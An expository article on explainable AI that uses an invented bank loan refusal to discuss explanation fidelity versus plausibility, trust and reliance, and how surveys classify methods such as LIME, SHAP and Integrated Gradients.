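# How surveys classify explainable AI methods, and how the fidelity of explanations relates to user trust

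## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods range from small models that a person can read line by line to separate programs that probe a large model and estimate which parts of the input affected its output. Since 2018, researchers have published dozens of surveys that try to classify these methods. Much of the work they cover assumes that explanations make people trust a system more, but experiments have not settled whether they do.

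### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a computer model's output. The model is a mathematical function that takes in a description of an applicant and returns a number, in this case the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The items in the description are called features. Hers are an income of €42,000, debt repayments that take 45% of that income, two late payments in the past year, and a postcode. The bank trained the model by running a learning procedure over several hundred thousand past loans with known outcomes. The procedure adjusted the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the estimates fitted those outcomes, so nobody at the bank specified how to weigh the features. The trained model returns 0.12 for an average applicant and 0.31 for her, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.25 or above.

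If the model were a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted features, a loan officer could check the refusal by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and cites interpretability as a motive. An explanation that people read directly from such a model is called intrinsic. A model is a black box if people cannot follow its computation. The bank's model could be one because it is a large neural network that chains together millions of small calculations, or because the vendor who sold it keeps its workings secret. Someone then has to apply a separate procedure to the finished model to explain the refusal, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation.

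Many outputs need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), exempt systems whose errors have no significant consequences or whose problem is studied well enough that people trust their decisions, and give ad servers and postcode sorting as examples. Credit scoring fits neither exemption well. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across three large US credit bureaus. Such a gap can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage.

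What might the bank tell her? Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, sort explanations by the form they take, and for data in rows and columns their list includes rules, feature scores, typical examples and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have changed the output). Applied to the loan, with a similar past case as the example, those forms look like this:

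| Form | Explanation of the refusal | Evidence that it is false of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model rejects anyone whose debts take over 40% of income and who has paid late at least once. | An applicant meets both conditions and gets the loan. |
| Feature scores | Starting from the average of 0.12, debts add 0.11, late payments add 0.09, income subtracts 0.01 and postcode adds nothing. | A rerun with a typical postcode gives a very different estimate. |
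| Similar past case | Last March the bank refused an applicant with nearly the same debts and late payments. | The two refusals depended on different features. |
| Change that reverses the decision | With debts at 30% of income, she would have got the loan. | A rerun at 30% still ends in refusal. |

### Fidelity and plausibility

Suppose an analyst at the bank reruns her application, changing one feature at a time. With debts at 30% of income, the estimate barely moves, to 0.30, and she still gets no loan. With a typical postcode, it falls to 0.14 and she gets the loan. The model refused her because of where she lives, so the rule, the scores and the reversing change all describe it incorrectly. The past case may still be accurate if the earlier applicant came from the same district, since the model may have treated the two alike. But a reader who sees large debts in both files will conclude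 that debt was the reason.

All four explanations would nonetheless convince most people, since lenders do refuse applicants over their debts. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the usual terms "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness", or "fidelity", for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility in this sense does not depend on whether the model was correct or whether the explanation is faithful.

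Conversely, the bank could send the applicant every parameter and every multiplication that led to 0.31, but nobody could use such a document to contest a refusal. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that a complete explanation of this sort always exists for a neural network. They give the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier, which has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture.

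A faithful explanation can also be short, readable and unconvincing. "The postcode raised the estimate" is true of the bank's model, but most people would reject it as a reason to deny someone credit. The explanation is useful because it provokes that reaction. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled animals as wolves rather than huskies solely because there was snow in the background. Knowing this reveals that the classifier is broken, which a more sensible-looking explanation, such as the shape of the muzzle, would have hidden. The postcode example also shows that the word "plausible" is used loosely. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) calls an explanation plausible if a human expert can interpret it, while Jacovi and Goldberg call it plausible if it is convincing. The postcode explanation meets the first definition but not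 the second.

"Fidelity" has a narrower use as well. Guidotti and colleagues apply it to a surrogate, a simple model that somebody fits to imitate the black box, and measure how often the two agree:

fidelity = (number of test inputs on which surrogate and black box give the same output) / (number of test inputs)

A short rule list that matches the bank's model on 930 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 93%, regardless of its accuracy, which compares outputs with actual repayment. But agreement on outputs does not guarantee agreement on reasons. If the most indebted applicants in a city live in the districts that the model scores lower, a rule about debt could reproduce most of the refusals and still give the wrong cause. To infer shared reasoning from matching outputs, the field relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning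 process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but leave its merits to later work.

Many authors do not distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, group both under a single criterion, how accurately the explanation reflects the model. Where an author does not separate the two, "fidelity" can stand for both. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they test fidelity through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

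Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking users whether an explanation is faithful, since a person who could tell would already understand the model and would need no explanation. They also caution against inferring fidelity from how well users perform, and they illustrate the problem with a fictional text classifier. Its explanations highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the classifier more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning. An explanation can therefore help people while being wholly unfaithful, which makes it harder to infer an explanation's quality from users' satisfaction or success.

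### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The loan officer behind the refusal letter sees the model's output, perhaps with an explanation, and decides whether to follow it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe trust as a person's attitude towards a system. Reliance is a decision or action that takes the system's recommendation into account. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify the trust.

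The officer may trust the model but still decide the large loans herself because she trusts her own judgement more, which is trust without reliance. She may also follow the model when she has little trust in it, because sixty files are waiting. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses this second situation as "reliance without trust". In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on automation. They also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

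The officer's attitude and behaviour do not make the model trustworthy. Visser and colleagues borrow an account from research on trust between people, in which trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Integrity here means adhering to principles that the trusting person accepts. A model that gives lower scores to everyone in certain districts might predict defaults very well, and so have ability but lack integrity. The officer could still trust it completely for years if the explanations she saw mentioned only debts.

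Experimenters have not always distinguished these concepts. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and found that they did so more often when given certain explanations. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire and found that the explanation interface did not affect reported trust. By the definitions above, the studies measured different things, so their results do not conflict.

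More reliance is not always better, either. Visser and colleagues call it disuse when a person ignores a system that is right, and overtrust when a person follows one that is wrong, although "overtrust" here describes behaviour. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Suppose the bank's model gives the right recommendation on 90 of 100 applications. An officer who follows every recommendation makes 90 correct decisions. A second officer overrides 20 recommendations, which corrects eight of the model's ten errors but rejects twelve sound recommendations. He makes 86 correct decisions because his disuse adds more errors than he avoids by reducing overtrust. An explanation should help people distinguish the model's right recommendations from its wrong ones, and neither a questionnaire score nor a simple count of agreement can show whether it does.

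### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Researchers disagree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) adopts computer scientist Tim Miller's definition of interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably. Löfström and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as something an explanation method actively does for a user. For Gilpin and colleagues, explainability is the stronger requirement, because an explainable system must be interpretable and also complete, able to answer relevant questions and withstand an audit. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) distinguish the words by audience, using interpretability for developers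 and explainability for end users.

Under these definitions, the bank's rule list could be interpretable but not explainable, or both, or either one depending on who reads it. Lipton complained in 2016 that interpretability had no agreed meaning and that papers used the term as though it were mathematical. He proposed that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first define the term and then show that the model meets the definition. Most later surveys do define it, but they seldom use the same definition.

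### Why the surveys multiplied from 2018

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the wish to explain computer decisions to John McCarthy's 1958 proposal for programs that would reason in a formal language people could understand. They date the abbreviation XAI to 2004, though the term caught on later, through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's programme, the best known in the field, had two goals according to Schwalbe and Finzel: to produce explainable models without losing performance, and to help users understand the systems they work with. One of the benefits it aimed for was greater trust in learned models.

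The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, added urgency with its clauses on automated decisions about individuals. A few months earlier, Guidotti and colleagues had written that these clauses introduced a right to explanation "to some extent", while acknowledging that legal scholars disagreed about their scope. They added that the right would remain a "dead letter" without technology that could explain black boxes. In discussing the same regulation, Lipton had already raised the harder problem of how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely soothing.

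By 2018 there were too many explanation methods for anyone to keep track of. Guidotti and colleagues released their survey that February because they found many scattered results and no systematic classification. In June, Gilpin and colleagues complained that nobody had standardised explanations or assessed them systematically. In September, *IEEE Access* published Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), which introduced newcomers to what its abstract calls a young and rapidly growing body of research. Three years later, Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 of the most cited and current surveys.

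Lipton warned that developers who optimise post-hoc explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this with college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. In the loan example, this could happen without any intent to deceive. If the bank tested several explanations on its applicants and kept the ones they found most satisfying, it would soon drop the postcode from its explanations and keep the debts. Gilpin and colleagues called it "fundamentally unethical" to raise trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand.

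Anyone using this literature needs to know how the surveys classify explanation methods, where their schemes disagree, and whether trust rises and falls with fidelity. DARPA's goals suggest that it should, while Lipton's warning suggests that developers could increase trust by sacrificing fidelity. Visser and colleagues report mixed and inconclusive evidence on whether explanations raise trust, and they pass on one possible reason, which is that an explanation may reveal a fault the user would otherwise have missed. A loan officer who learned about the postcode would rightly trust the bank's model less.

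## How surveys classify explanation methods, and where they disagree

Surveys of explainable AI often sort the same methods differently. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) mentions six papers from 2021 alone that presented a taxonomy of explanation methods. Some of the differences are only in wording, and many more arise because authors force a method with several properties into a single category. A few are contradictions that would remain even if everyone defined their terms the same way.

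### Three dimensions that most surveys share

Speith found three distinctions that recur across the literature and calls them stage, applicability and scope.

Stage separates intrinsic from post-hoc explanations. Many authors write "ante-hoc" or "by design" for "intrinsic". They usually count linear regression, rule lists, decision trees and k-nearest-neighbour models as intrinsic. The usual condition is that the model must be small. A decision tree reaches an output through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and a k-nearest-neighbour model treats a case like the most similar past cases.

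Applicability concerns what a post-hoc procedure needs from the model. A model-agnostic procedure only feeds the model inputs and records its outputs, so the analyst could use it on a model whose vendor keeps its workings secret. A model-specific procedure uses the internals of one kind of model, such as the questions in a decision tree or the gradients of a neural network, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. To use one on the vendor's model, the analyst would need the vendor's cooperation.

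Scope is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. A local explanation covers this refusal, and a global explanation covers how the model treats applicants in general. Langer and colleagues (2021), whose work Speith reviews, expect people affected by a decision to want local explanations, because they want to know whether the system discriminated against them. They expect regulators to care more about global ones.

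The three dimensions have two values each, which would give eight combinations. Speith allows only six because, in that account, applicability applies only to post-hoc methods. Sokol and Flach, whom Speith also reviews, add intermediate values to two of the dimensions. They place "cohort" between local and global, which would suit an explanation of how the model treats all applicants from one district, and "model-class-specific" between model-agnostic and model-specific.

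### Four ways to build a taxonomy

The eleven papers that Speith reviewed had little in common beyond these dimensions. Speith chose them as representative work from 2019 to 2021, without a systematic search, and sorted them by the property each focused on.

Samek and Müller (2019) classify methods by functioning, meaning how a method extracts information from the model. Some methods perturb the input slightly and record how the output changes. Others exploit the model's structure, for instance by reading gradients. A third group works on explanations that other methods have produced, and Samek and Müller call the result a meta-explanation. Speith adds two categories from Arrieta and colleagues (2020): the extraction of examples, and architecture modification, in which developers replace parts of a network to make it simpler. Such a scheme helps people developing new methods, since they can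 see which mechanisms others have tried.

McDermid and colleagues (2021) classify methods mostly by the result they produce, such as feature scores or examples. Speith counts surrogate models as a third kind of result. Sorting by result is more useful to developers who already know what an application's users need. But the mechanism does not determine the result, since perturbing inputs can yield either feature scores or a surrogate. Developers can also build a surrogate by using the model's structure. Speith concludes that an adequate classification needs to include both mechanism and result.

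Five of the eleven papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach. They classify each method along several separate dimensions, starting with stage, applicability and scope, and add others as needed. Speith recommends this approach for an overview of the field and for interdisciplinary work, although the three core dimensions are technical. A psychologist might be more interested in which explanations match the way people think, which none of the three captures.

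In the remaining four papers, Arrieta and colleagues, Minh and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues (2021), and Belle and Papantonis (2021) mix these approaches. They draw a tree that divides methods by stage and then by applicability, with four categories at the bottom: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. These categories are based on different criteria. Simplification is what a method does, feature relevance is what it produces, "visual" describes how the result is displayed, and "local" describes its scope, so one method can belong in all four. Speith recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because the papers that use it cover so many methods, but also warns that the layout is "highly misleading" because it suggests that the categories are exclusive and equally important. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with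 the warning, since newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the problem.

Speith's four approaches are not equally well supported. The functioning-based and result-based approaches are each based on one paper, and neither paper includes all the categories that Speith lists under the approach.

### The question behind each survey

The best-known surveys differ partly because they were written for different readers. Guidotti and colleagues classified methods in 2018 by the problem a user wants to solve. As Bodria and colleagues summarise that scheme, it first separates explanation by design from black-box explanation. It then divides black-box explanation into explaining the whole model, explaining one outcome, and inspecting the model through a visual representation of how it works. A bank analyst who needs to explain one decision, for example, would go straight to outcome explanation.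 The scheme is convenient for someone with a definite task, but it combines stage and scope in one list, and a method that solves two of the problems belongs in two categories.

Arrieta and colleagues wrote for organisations that want to deploy AI responsibly, with fairness, explainability and accountability as central requirements. Their mixed scheme is more practical because it shows organisations which techniques exist for the kind of model they have. It also includes a separate taxonomy for deep learning, the family of large neural networks.

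Vilone and Longo (2021) start from the person who receives the explanation. Their main addition is output format, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. They argue that researchers had neglected this category although it affects who can use an explanation, and that numbers suit experts better than laypeople. Speith adds that text takes time to read and so may be a poor choice where people must decide quickly, such as when a loan officer has sixty files waiting.

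Bodria and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, reorganised that survey's scheme around the type of data. They write for readers who have a model and a dataset and want to know which explanations are available, so they concentrate on recent methods with working code. Some types of explanation are available for images and text but not for tabular data such as loan records. For images, these include saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output, and scores for concepts such as "stripes". This arrangement is easy to use, but it gives one procedure several names. For example, LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one input. Bodria and colleagues call it a feature-importance method when they discuss loan records and a saliency method when they discuss photographs.

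Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the schemes. They found that earlier taxonomies were mostly shallow, confined to a subfield, or useful only as a chapter outline for a survey, and that each of the more detailed collections contained properties missing from the others. From more than 50 surveys they assembled a single hierarchy of properties that a method can have, and they illustrated it with more than 50 methods. The hierarchy distinguishes the explanandum, the thing to be explained, from the explanator, the component that supplies the explanation. It is meant to give beginners an overview, help practitioners choose a method, and help researchers find untried combinations of properties. Describing methods by their properties avoids forcing each one into a single category, but a very full list can sacrifice the overview that people want from a taxonomy. Speith raises this objection to Sokol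 and Flach's more than 30 dimensions, and it applies to any scheme that aims to be complete.

### Where the labels conflict

Speith compared how the surveys label several popular methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, TCAV and counterfactuals. SHAP divides an output among the features by a rule from game theory. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input. TCAV measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. A dash means that Speith's comparison does not list the method for that survey.

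| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Leveraging structure |
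| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradient | Local perturbations |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – |

Much of the disagreement between surveys is over vocabulary, which a shared glossary would settle. "Feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are names for the same category. "Surrogate" and "simplification" also share a meaning, although a reader could easily take "simplification" to mean simplifying the original model. Schwalbe and Finzel list other names for building a surrogate from a model's inputs and outputs: model induction, model distillation, the student-teacher approach and reprojection. They also use "portability" for what Speith calls "applicability". Speith objects most strongly to "transparent" as a synonym for "intrinsic", because a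 deep network whose weights are all public is transparent in one ordinary sense but still impossible to understand.

A glossary would not explain why LIME is a surrogate in one column and a feature-importance method in another. Here both labels are correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the common form of LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients as

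g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Each z is 1 if the feature keeps its actual value and 0 if it takes a reference value, and φ₀ is the model's output for the reference. g is a surrogate, and φ₁ to φ_d are feature scores. The false feature scores for the refused loan fit this form, with the average of 0.12 as φ₀. When every z is 1, g returns the applicant's estimate of 0.31. When the z for debts is 0, g loses the 0.11 credited to debts and returns 0.20, which the analyst could compare with the real model's prediction. Some people call the method a surrogate, referring to g, and others call it feature importance, referring to the scores.

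The "visual" category overlaps with feature importance in much the same way. In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) compare a heat map from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of a picture, with a bar chart of feature scores from LIME. If both cover the same pixels or features, one can convert either into the other's form without losing information. They infer that comparing the two displays in a user study tests how the information is presented but doesn't show which explanation can express more.

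Counterfactuals also fit more than one category. A counterfactual is local because it concerns one decision, and example-based because it is itself an example of an input. Belle and Papantonis label it local in their overview but describe it in their section on simplification. TCAV is harder to classify. Samek and Müller treated it as a meta-explanation, possibly because it combines sensitivities from many pictures into one score. But it takes those sensitivities from the network, not from another explanation method, so it does not fit Speith's account of the category. Only two of the surveys compared classify each method, so the evidence for each mismatch is limited to two labels.

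Surveys contradict each other on whether DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are perturbation methods. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbation and Integrated Gradients does not, while Samek and Müller say the reverse. Both methods run the network on altered inputs and also pass information back through it. Integrated Gradients computes gradients at a series of altered inputs, and DeepLIFT runs the network on a reference input and then passes the differences back through its layers. Sarpong and Commey add that DeepLIFT, under one of its rules, converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps between inputs shrink. The surveys classify these closely related methods differently because they don't specify how much alteration of the input counts as perturbation.

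Surveys also disagree about whether model-specific methods can give local or visual explanations, but this is easier to settle. The classifications by Angelov et al. and by Belle and Papantonis exclude such explanations from model-specific methods, while those by Arrieta et al. and Minh et al. include them. As Speith points out, the exclusion is wrong, because gradient-based methods are model-specific and routinely explain a single output with a heat map.

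Authors also disagree about whether to classify intrinsic models by applicability. Speith restricts the category to post-hoc methods, while Barbiero and colleagues count every intrinsic explainer as model-specific. Bodria and colleagues follow neither approach consistently. They label two rule-based classifiers as intrinsic, but mark Interpretable Decision Sets as model-specific and Scalable-BRL as model-agnostic.

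Some labels in that survey are inconsistent. Bodria and colleagues mark LRP, which passes an output score back through a network's layers to the input, as model-agnostic in their overview for tabular data but as model-specific in their overview for images. Model-specific must be right, since LRP needs the network's connection weights. They list TCAV as local but describe its explanations as global. They also call SHAP model-agnostic, but by their own account only one of its five versions works on any model, so no single label fits them all.

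### Hard cases between intrinsic and post-hoc

Nearly every survey relies on the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation, which seems clearer than these categories. Decision trees are a good test of it because authors use them for both kinds of explanation.

Speith observes that a very large decision tree may be incomprehensible as a whole while its individual classifications remain traceable. For example, a tree that applies 20 yes-or-no tests before each output can have up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, end points, but a loan officer could still follow the 20 answers that led to a particular refusal. Such a tree would offer an intrinsic local explanation but no usable global one, so a global explanation would require a post-hoc method. Belle and Papantonis likewise acknowledge that supposedly intrinsic models sometimes require post-hoc explanation.

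Schwalbe and Finzel define interpretable models as those that need no additional method to explain them, except when a model's structure is too complex for the person "at hand" to process. The exception is sensible, but it means a survey cannot call a model interpretable without specifying for whom. A bank's statistician may be able to interpret a decision tree that an applicant cannot.

A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree may be readable, but Speith groups forests with deep neural networks as opaque. Bodria and colleagues describe several methods that condense a forest, including one that groups similar trees and presents a typical tree from each group. They classify this method as post-hoc because the forest still makes the decisions. They also describe RuleFit, which trains an ensemble of trees, turns each path through each tree into a rule, and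 weights the rules. They classify it as intrinsic because it uses those rules to make its predictions. They give both labels to MAPLE, which combines a random forest with a linear model fitted near one input, because it can either explain another model or make predictions on its own.

The opposite problem arises when a readable model explains an unreadable one. TREPAN, a method from 1996, builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and chooses the tree's questions partly for how well they preserve agreement with the network. Bodria and colleagues classify it as post-hoc. If the bank used TREPAN, the tree would be a post-hoc explanation for as long as the network decided on loans. If the bank switched the network off and let the tree decide, the same tree would become intrinsic, and its explanations would become exactly faithful. Stage therefore depends on how an explanation relates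 to the model that makes the decision, not on the shape of the tree.

Attention weights are harder to classify. Many language models compute them while processing a text, and they show how strongly the model relates each word to the others. Bodria and colleagues treat a matrix of these weights as one type of explanation for text. One reason to call the weights intrinsic is that the model produces them itself, without a second procedure. But they are only one intermediate step in a computation that nobody can follow in full, and researchers dispute whether they reveal why the model gave its output. Calling them intrinsic therefore tells readers where the numbers came from, but it doesn't imply that the model is understandable, as it would for a short rule list.

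Some methods listed as "intrinsic" don't explain a model. MMD-critic picks typical examples from a dataset, along with unusual ones that the typical examples represent poorly. Bodria and colleagues say that it works "before the model" and analyses only the data, but they have to label every method intrinsic or post-hoc, and they label this one intrinsic. They label neural additive models post-hoc, although these are predictive models that train a separate network for each feature and add up the results. This looks like a mistake, because they define explanation by design as having reasons directly accessible in the model, and they treat the Explainable Boosting Machine, which also adds up one function per feature, as transparent.

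### A formal definition

Barbiero and colleagues hoped to end such arguments with what they call the first mathematically rigorous definitions of the field's main terms. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by the types of their inputs and outputs and by how the processes combine. In their notation a trained model is a process

μ: X × P → Y

which takes inputs X and parameters P and returns outputs Y. An explainer is another process,

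η: X′ × P′ → Y′ × E′

which has inputs and parameters of its own and returns an explanation E′ along with any output. The classes of explainer differ in what they receive as X′:

| Class of explainer | What it receives as X′ |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Entries from a database |
| Post-hoc | Y × X × P: the model's outputs, inputs and parameters |
| Model-agnostic | Y × X: the model's outputs and inputs |
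| Model-specific | Y × X × P: the model's outputs, inputs and parameters |

Under this definition, the imitating tree that TREPAN builds is post-hoc because TREPAN uses the outputs of another, finished model, whereas a tree that the bank trains directly on past loans is intrinsic. The tree with a million end points is also intrinsic, because the definition does not depend on size.

That answer is the opposite of Schwalbe and Finzel's. Barbiero and colleagues define an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or an interpretation that gives such sentences a meaning, and they do not require that anyone be able to read it. This definition draws a clear line by leaving out human understanding, which is a serious drawback because that understanding is why people wanted the distinction. A random forest that returned all its thousands of rules with each output would seem to qualify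 as an intrinsic explainer, and so would a network that returned its attention weights.

The definitions also conflict with one another, though the formal notation helps by making the conflicts visible. Post-hoc and model-specific explainers receive the same inputs, so the notation doesn't distinguish them. A model-agnostic explainer does not receive the parameters and so, taken literally, is not post-hoc, yet Barbiero and colleagues list surrogate methods such as LIME as both. They could fix this by letting every post-hoc explainer receive the parameters and allowing some to ignore them, which their mathematics permits, but they would then need to add that a model-specific explainer must use the parameters. Even this would not explain their statement that all intrinsic explainers are model-specific, since an intrinsic explainer has no separate model from which to take outputs or parameters.

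### Attempts to reconcile the schemes

One of Speith's three proposed remedies is a combined taxonomy that keeps the dimensions of stage, applicability and scope, and adds functioning, result and output format. A method can have more than one value on a dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. This handles overlap well but is less successful with the methods on which the surveys agreed least. Speith places both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, reasoning that a counterfactual shows which input values would have to change and TCAV shows the relevance of a concept. None of the surveys in the comparison had put either method there, so the combined taxonomy gives each a third label.

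Speith also suggested a public database in which people could search and compare methods by these dimensions. It would extend the fact sheets that Sokol and Flach designed to describe a method on their many dimensions. Somebody filling in the database would still have to decide whether DeepLIFT works by perturbation, so the disagreement would remain, but it would at least be visible.

The last proposal is a decision tree for choosing a method, modelled on work by Arya and colleagues. The first question would be whether the system already exists or the bank can still design an understandable one. Later questions would cover the kind of result people need, and the same question could appear on several branches. Different fields could have different trees, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. This proposal seems the most practical of the three, because an analyst can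 say what the bank needs without first knowing which category a method belongs to.

More recent authors have tended either to narrow the subject or to change what they classify. Sarpong and Commey, writing in July 2026, narrow it to methods that give each feature a score for a single output. They classify these methods by the mathematical choices that a user has to make, knowingly or not:

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
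|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | With what are we comparing this input? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | By what route do we get from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity do we pass back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

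Allowing a method to appear in several rows removes the contradiction over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Both need a reference, but Integrated Gradients follows a path, while DeepLIFT follows a conservation rule.

The choices also distinguish explanations that the older dimensions classify identically. Sarpong and Commey use Integrated Gradients to explain why a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). If the reference is (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for each feature is the value of the other feature, α, whose integral from 0 to 1 is ½, so each feature gets a score of ½. If the reference is (1, 0), only the second feature changes along the path. The first feature gets 0, and the second, whose gradient is now always 1, gets 1. The model, input and method are the same, and all the usual labels (post-hoc,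 model-specific, local, feature importance) apply equally to both explanations. Neither explanation is mistaken, because using (0, 0) compares the input with having neither feature, while using (1, 0) compares it with already having the first.

For the bank, this would be the difference between comparing the applicant with an average customer and comparing her with someone who narrowly got a loan. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist of ten items that researchers should report with any such scores. Their scheme reduces disagreement more clearly than any other proposed so far, but only within one family of methods. They leave out counterfactuals, rules, examples and models that are interpretable by design, and they treat TCAV only as a neighbouring case.

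In *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), Zhong (2026) classifies the operations that produce an explanation rather than whole methods. Each operation has one of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, post-hoc analysis, or aggregation, which means selecting and wording the findings for a particular audience. Arrows between the operations show which findings each one uses. Every claim in the finished explanation must link to a record of its source, assumptions and limitations.

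The assignment rules are specific enough to apply to the hard cases. Reading a mechanism that the model uses to predict counts as model interpretation, while fitting a surrogate or computing feature scores counts as post-hoc analysis, even if the method uses the model's internals to work faster. Following the 20 answers in the large tree is therefore model interpretation, and building the imitating tree is post-hoc analysis. One method can involve several categories, so there is no need to classify it as a whole as intrinsic or post-hoc. For a method that searches a random forest for counterfactuals, Zhong assigns reading the end points of the trees to model interpretation, searching among them to post-hoc analysis, and checking what the forest returns for each candidate to output interpretation.

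Zhong treats the other shared dimensions similarly. Scope depends on the question asked and the evidence examined. LIME, for example, explains one decision, but an analyst can combine its scores from many decisions into a global explanation. Applicability is a property of each implementation, which removes the difficulty of classifying the five versions of SHAP.

An operation graph improves on a single label, but whether it reduces disagreement between people classifying the same method is unknown. Zhong coded the methods, and acknowledges that low agreement among independent coders would count against the rules. An operation graph also takes much longer to produce and read than "local, post-hoc, model-agnostic", so people will probably keep using the short labels when they need to find a method quickly. New schemes also continue to appear. Among the newer ones that Zhong compares with GFGE,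 Wang and colleagues match explanations to the people who need them at each stage of a system's life, while Cousineau and Dara, and Elsayed and colleagues, classify or select techniques by mechanism and level of interpretability.

The bank cannot learn from any of these schemes whether an explanation is true of its model. Zhong states that fitting a method into the framework does not establish the method's fidelity. Speith considered making fidelity a separate dimension, and suggested that model-specific methods do better on it because they take the model's internals into account. There is some evidence against inferring a method's fidelity from its category in this way. Bodria and colleagues tested nine methods on image classifiers by removing or restoring the pixels each method had marked as important and recording how the classifiers' accuracy changed. RISE, which needs only the classifier's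 outputs for partly masked images, had the best score more often than any of the methods that use the classifier's internals.

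## Models that are interpretable by design

Suppose the bank scraps its black box and decides loans with a point score. A late payment in the past year adds 2 points, high debt adds 1, and high income subtracts 2. The bank refuses anyone who scores 1 or more. The applicant from the earlier example has late payments and high debt, and if the bank counts €42,000 as a high income, her score is

2 + 1 − 2 = 1

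and the bank refuses her. Without the late payments she would score −1, and without the high debt 0, so either change would get her the loan. Nobody needs to fit a separate explanation or test whether it is true of the model, because the sum she reads is the sum that decided her application. The explanation's fidelity is exact.

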